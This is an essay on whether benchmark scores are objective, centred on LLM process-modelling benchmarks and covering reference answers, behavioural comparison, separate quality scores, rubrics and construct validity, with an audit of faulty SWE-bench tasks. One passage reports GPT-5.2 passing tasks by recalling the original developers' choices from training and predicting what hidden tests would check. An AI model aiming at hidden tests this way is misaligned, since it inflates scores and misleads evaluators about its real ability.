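The first version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how much a comparison of judges can depend on which labels annotators would have accepted. It compared five judges on rating comments for toxicity. Because the dataset recorded only single choices, the team had to assume how many of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would have, the figures were 55% for Sonnet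 and 84% for Mistral Small. The usual test ranked Sonnet first in both cases. One measure based on response sets ranked Mistral Small first at 0%, although it was by far the worse of the two. At 30%, the same measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, which made the same decision as people on 79% of comments. Asking annotators for their response sets would avoid having to guess them afterwards.

A simpler change is to offer raters a "maybe" option and tell them to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

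## In what sense a benchmark score can be objective

A benchmark score can be objective in at least three senses. It is repeatable if anyone who computes it from the same models and reference gets the same number. It rests on an agreed reference if competent judges would all settle on that reference. It is independent if it tracks how good the models are, no matter who made the reference.

Differences between readers don't make a score less repeatable. Once a team has chosen its reference and matching rule, Model A, the sound model that merged two steps, will get a Jaccard index of 1/6 every time. But a score can vary when an LLM judge gives different verdicts between runs, or when a team splits merged tasks by hand, as Klievtsova and colleagues do, because another team might split them differently.

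The damage to agreement is more obvious. Even with shared guidelines, PET's annotators disagreed on about a third of the flow links. A benchmark with a single reference also requires judges to agree that the reference is the only good model, and they could all accept it as good without thinking that.

Independence matters most to someone choosing a system, and independence and agreement can each occur without the other. If every modeller had learned to draw one task per verb, they would agree on the reference, but a coarse model would still score lower even if it suited its readers better. Conversely, Jha's two groups of annotators often disagreed but still ranked the language models in the same order.

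### An argument against the single reference

The evidence on how readers differ suggests the following argument.

1. Some texts allow several adequate models.
2. The benchmark fixes one of them as the reference.
3. The metric counts departures from the reference.
4. So the score mixes the quality of a model with its closeness to a convention.
5. So the score is not, on its own, an objective measure of quality.

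Some texts almost certainly allow several adequate models. Smirnov drew three for the forecast text, and all three can be adequate unless a text can have only one correct diagram. But for the two shortest texts in Klievtsova and colleagues' test, every correct GPT model was identical to the reference. How much the argument matters for a benchmark depends on how many of its texts allow more than one adequate model.

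Most process modelling benchmarks fix one answer, though some keep several references or count annotators' votes. Fixing one answer is also common elsewhere. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and 40.7% of the benchmarks scored answers only by exact matching. This is harmless for a question like what 17 times 3 makes, but it is a problem when good answers can differ.

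Some metrics allow different wording but still penalise a different level of detail or an inferred step. They therefore count enough harmless differences as errors for the argument to hold.

Counting errors and harmless departures together can reverse a ranking. Suppose system X makes two errors and six harmless departures, while system Y makes five errors and one harmless departure. Y is closer to the reference, with six departures against eight, although it makes more than twice as many errors. If both systems had made six harmless departures, X would have ranked first. The combined count is therefore most misleading when systems have different styles. The score still has some value, since a very low one was a bad sign in Klievtsova and colleagues' test.

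Changing the reference can change the order in which a benchmark ranks models, as it did for Models B and C. A defender of the benchmark could reply that all measurement needs conventions, and that nobody calls a mountain's height subjective because it depends on where surveyors put sea level. But moving sea level changes every height by the same amount, so the order of the mountains stays the same.

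A model's closeness to a particular reference is an objective fact, just as a town's distance from Paris is. But distance from Paris is a poor guide to whether a town is a nice place to live, and closeness to the reference may likewise be poor evidence of a model's quality.

### Stating the level of detail in advance

Much of the variation arises because the benchmark doesn't specify what the diagram is for. If the instructions asked for a one-page overview for managers, or listed the tasks to include, a modeller who chose another level of detail would have failed to follow them. I think this is the best reply to the argument, and one benchmark tests a strong version of it.

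For *Evaluating large language models on business process modeling* (2025), a separate study from the one on hallucination, Kourani, Berti and colleagues wrote 20 process descriptions together with their reference models. The descriptions have 79 to 230 words, and the reference models have 8 to 26 activities. In the prompt, they list the reference model's task labels in random order and tell the language model to use them. With such a list, nobody would draw Model A or add "pack goods".

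The team also tried two of the texts without the list, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In a text about product development, both systems merged "conduct initial research" and "conduct feasibility studies" into one task, and three tests of a prototype into another. In a longer text about university enrolment, both found 24 of the 26 activities but left out "graduate" and "withdraw". The text mentions these only to say that the process repeats each semester until the student graduates or withdraws, so a modeller could reasonably treat them as conditions for ending the loop instead of as tasks.

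The list removes differences that a reference-based score would otherwise penalise. But it also removes part of the job, because the language model no longer has to work out what the tasks are, as Kourani and colleagues acknowledge. Naming the intended reader instead would keep that part of the job but leave more room for disagreement about the answer.

Neither instruction specifies the order of the work. Kourani and colleagues deliberately left some details of the structure ambiguous, such as whether two tasks happen one after the other or at the same time, to see whether language models could infer them from the context. The reference still has only one answer. This is a fair test when the context settles the matter, but otherwise a modeller loses points over a deliberate ambiguity.

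A stated purpose also makes the result conditional. If the score measures how well a system draws diagrams for managers, for example, the human resources department may need a different system. The result can still be objective, just as a map can be objectively good for drivers even if it is bad for hikers.

### Answers that a machine can check

Some tasks don't need a reference answer. A proof assistant such as Lean checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before it. A ten-line proof and a two-hundred-line proof of the same theorem both pass if they are valid. Lean doesn't compare either with a model proof, so the argument against using a single reference doesn't apply.

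People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, since a valid proof of a badly translated theorem proves something else. But this takes much less judgement than grading the whole proof, and anyone who knows the subject can do it.

Code looks similar, because a grader can run a program and check what it does, however it is written. But a finite set of tests has to stand in for the whole job. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A language model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and has to fix the problem without seeing the tests. The tests come from the project developers' own fix. Three experts reviewed each task before it entered the benchmark.

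Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in many of the tasks. At least six software engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in process modelling.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Equivalent in a process model benchmark |
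|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on unnecessary details of the implementation | 35.5% | Insisting on the reference's own labels or level of detail |
| Tests check for things the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | A step in the reference that the text doesn't imply |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a programmer who fixes the problem with a function of another name fails. In another, the original developers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

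Together, the faults affect 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. The audit covered only tasks that o3 found hard, and these 82 make up roughly 16% of the whole benchmark. If no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so on that assumption most of its shortfall from 100% was due to faulty tasks rather than lack of ability.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of these needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the project had introduced such a parameter at about that version, and a prediction of what the hidden tests would check. The model had learned the original developers' choice in training, much as a process modelling system could learn the habits of whoever drew the references.

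OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. The best systems passed 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that those systems passed.

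Some tests were too lenient, covering so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault engineers most often named as the main one. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1%. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks in all, and the agent-assisted review counted 200. Deciding whether a test is fair therefore also takes judgement.

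Running tests gives a far more repeatable score than asking experts, although OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. Independence is harder to achieve, because whoever writes the tests has to separate what the job requires from how one developer happened to do it, and a single reference model does not separate the two.

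### Comparing what the diagrams permit

Many process models can be run in a simulation, so Kourani and colleagues compare two diagrams by the sequences of work they permit, not by their boxes and arrows. They simulate the reference diagram to produce a log containing every possible sequence once, with no loop running more than twice, and then check the language model's diagram against the log. Fitness measures how much of the logged behaviour the diagram can reproduce, and precision measures how well it avoids permitting anything else. The score is the harmonic mean of the two.

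The 16 language models, all from 2024 or earlier and long since surpassed, had average scores from 0.72 to 0.93. The reference models averaged only 0.98 against their own logs, because a loop allows endless repetitions that no finite log can contain. The averages were fairly steady, with four runs of Gemini 1.5 Pro averaging between 0.86 and 0.88.

This improves on counting links, because two diagrams that arrange their symbols differently but permit the same sequences behave identically in the test. But the method still relies on the reference permitting the right sequences. The product development text mentions "initial research and feasibility studies", and the reference lets the two happen in either order. A modeller might well put the research first because of the word "initial".

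To see the effect, count only complete sequences and ignore the rest of the process:

| | Reference allows either order, model fixes one | Reference fixes one order, model allows either |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1/2 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1/2 |
| Harmonic mean | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both modellers lose a third of the score for choosing a different reading from the benchmark's makers. The study's measures give partial credit for sequences that nearly fit, so the actual penalty would be smaller.

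The method also can't measure how much a mistake matters. For the same text, Llama 3.2 90B produced a diagram that put the tests outside the loop for refining the prototype, so nobody would test the prototype again after changing it. The team considered this a major flaw, but the diagram scored 0.83, higher than the average score of ten of the 16 systems.

Comparing behaviour still leaves the level of detail undecided. A log that records "receive order" and "check order" can't be replayed on a diagram with a single box called "process order" unless someone first decides which steps the box covers. In this benchmark, the list of labels fixed the level of detail.

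### Separate scores for separate qualities

A single number also doesn't show in which respects a model is good or bad. BEF4LLM, the framework by Lauer and colleagues, therefore scores syntax, readability and meaning separately. A fourth score covers whether the file is valid, because a language model can produce a file that no modelling software will open. The framework combines 39 measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

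To compare systems with people, the team asked five consultants with several years' experience to model nine German process descriptions. The table shows their average scores and those of Llama 3.3 70B, the best language model on the same texts.

| | Consultants | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid file | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Syntax | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Readability | 0.737 | 0.876 |
| Meaning | 0.515 | 0.501 |
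| Average without file validity | 0.712 | 0.756 |
| Average of all four | 0.784 | 0.817 |

The paper states that the experts did best when file validity is counted, but in its own figures Llama scores higher on both averages. The separate scores are more useful than either average because they show that nearly all of Llama's lead comes from readability.

That score mostly rewards small, simple diagrams. For size, a diagram with fewer than 30 nodes gets full marks, one with 45 gets half and one with more than 81 gets none. The detailed diagram that AOK's human resources department needs would also get none. The consultants may have lost points because they drew more of the process rather than because they drew it badly. Lauer and colleagues warn that simpler isn't always better, and that readability makes sense only alongside the score for meaning.

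In the main experiment, with 105 texts, language models with higher average readability scores tended to have lower average meaning scores. The rank correlation between the published averages across the eleven models is about −0.6, using the lower of two conflicting readability figures for Qwen3 14B, which is the one that fits the model's published average. An equal-weighted average therefore hides some of the differences that the separate scores show. The choice of weights can also determine who scores higher. If syntax and readability count equally, the consultants overtake Llama only when meaning makes up more than about five sixths of the total. Lauer and colleagues chose equal weights because they had no evidence for others, and they caution against using the averages as a general measure of quality.

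Syntax scores depend least on how someone reads the text, since the measures use only the diagram. But some of these measures go beyond the rules of the notation. One gives a higher score to diagrams with a single end event, although the BPMN standard allows several. Another requires a matching gateway wherever branches rejoin, and human modellers often leave that gateway out.

The score for meaning brings back the original problem, because it averages seven kinds of similarity to a single reference. The consultants scored highest, at only 0.515. This doesn't mean they got half of each process wrong, since an average of similarities isn't a percentage of correct answers. But if the reference is supposed to be complete and correct, it is odd that experienced professionals end up so far from it.

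Comparing the consultants' 45 diagrams with one another could help to explain why. If their diagrams of the same text resemble one another no more than they resemble the reference, the score of 0.515 probably reflects only ordinary variation between experts. If they resemble one another much more closely, the reference is the outlier, and the benchmark's makers should review it.

### Counting the corrections

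Friedrich scored diagrams by the changes needed to turn them into the reference. Fettke and Houy find this idea easy to interpret, because a better model should need less rework. An evaluator can also give more weight to changes that take more effort.

This has the same weakness as counting links as long as the target is the reference. Counting the corrections that a particular user makes before accepting the diagram would be different. The table compares the two for the clerk example, where adding, removing or renaming one box or arrow counts as one correction. The manager wants an overview, and the trainer wants to teach new clerks each action separately. Suppose also that the clerks do pack the goods.

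| Model | To match the original reference | For the manager | For the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (merges) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B (adds) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C (omits) | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Model A is again the worst when measured against the reference. The manager has no complaint about Model A and would only rename a box in Model C, from "receive order" to "receive and check order". The trainer needs to split the merged box in Model A and add the missing check to Model C. Both users would keep the packing step. The number of corrections now depends on a purpose that someone can state rather than the taste of whoever drew the reference.

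This measure assumes that users notice what is wrong and change only what needs changing. Someone who has never worked in the shop may not realise that Model C lacks a check, and would then give a faulty diagram a perfect score. People may also leave a mediocre diagram alone because fixing it is tedious. An evaluator would need users who know the work, and probably more than one.

Fettke and Houy argue that a comparison of systems should also include the time and money each model takes, which leaves a set of reasonable trade-offs and no single winner. A diagram that takes a minute but needs four corrections could be more useful than a perfect one that takes a day.

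### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. For the clerk's order, the criteria might include that nothing ships before someone has checked the order and that no step contradicts the text. Model B meets both, and Model C fails the first. Model A passes if "process order" makes the check clear enough for the intended reader, and that is the right question to debate.

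OpenAI now favours expert grading for some purposes. It cites GDPval, a benchmark in which specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. This takes a lot of expert time, but it avoids hidden tests, which can reject a good solution just because a function has the wrong name.

A rubric assumes that its author has listed everything that matters and nothing else. The coding tests that checked for unmentioned features show how easily an extra requirement can slip in. A rubric also assumes that reviewers apply the criteria in the same way. Bean and colleagues had experts use a detailed codebook for their review, but when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52.

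Fettke and Houy call expert opinion "inherently subjective" and doubt that anyone can control its quality in large evaluations. This is a good objection if objectivity means repeatability, because another reviewer may well give a different grade. But an expert who accepts both a coarse and a fine diagram may be a more independent judge of quality than a program that accepts only one. Link counts and expert grades have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both.

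### Testing whether a score measures quality

Social scientists speak of construct validity when a test is meant to measure an abstract concept such as intelligence. Bean and colleagues define a benchmark's construct validity as how far its score provides evidence for claims about the ability being tested. Fettke and Houy regard the validity of the usual process model measures as unknown and grant them only face validity, meaning that the measures look plausible.

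Benchmarks outside process modelling have this problem too. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity, a generous count that included articles whose authors merely suggested that their design reflected what users want. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. "A good process model" is contested too. Where labels are subjective, the review recommends metrics that capture their variability instead of exact matching or a single combined answer.

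*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test validity from the scores themselves. Benchmarks of the same ability should rank systems in a similar order (convergence), and benchmarks of different abilities should agree less (discrimination). The results support a 2025 call by Hanna Wallach, who also worked on this paper, and others for benchmark makers to define their concepts more carefully.

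The team ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests of different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as strongly as with tests of their own kind. One score from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. That score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

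Desai and colleagues point out that a low correlation between two benchmarks is hard to interpret. One may be invalid, or both may be valid measures of different things that share a name. Scores based on a coarse reference and a fine one could correlate poorly for the second reason, because drawing a good overview and drawing good working instructions may be different skills.

High correlations between benchmarks can also mislead. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a task structure or scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. Two process modelling benchmarks that both count links against verb-by-verb references may rank systems alike because they share that convention, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either measures quality.

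A better test for process modelling would use measures that have as little in common as possible. Researchers could have the same systems model the same texts, then rank them by shared links, by the corrections real users make, and by an expert rubric. If link counts ranked the systems much as the users and experts did, that would be good evidence for using link counts where the other two measures are too expensive. Researchers should also check how each ranking relates to the average number of tasks per diagram. If the systems that rank highest by link count are simply those that draw about as many tasks as the reference, and users don't correct their diagrams any less, the benchmark is mostly measuring level of detail.
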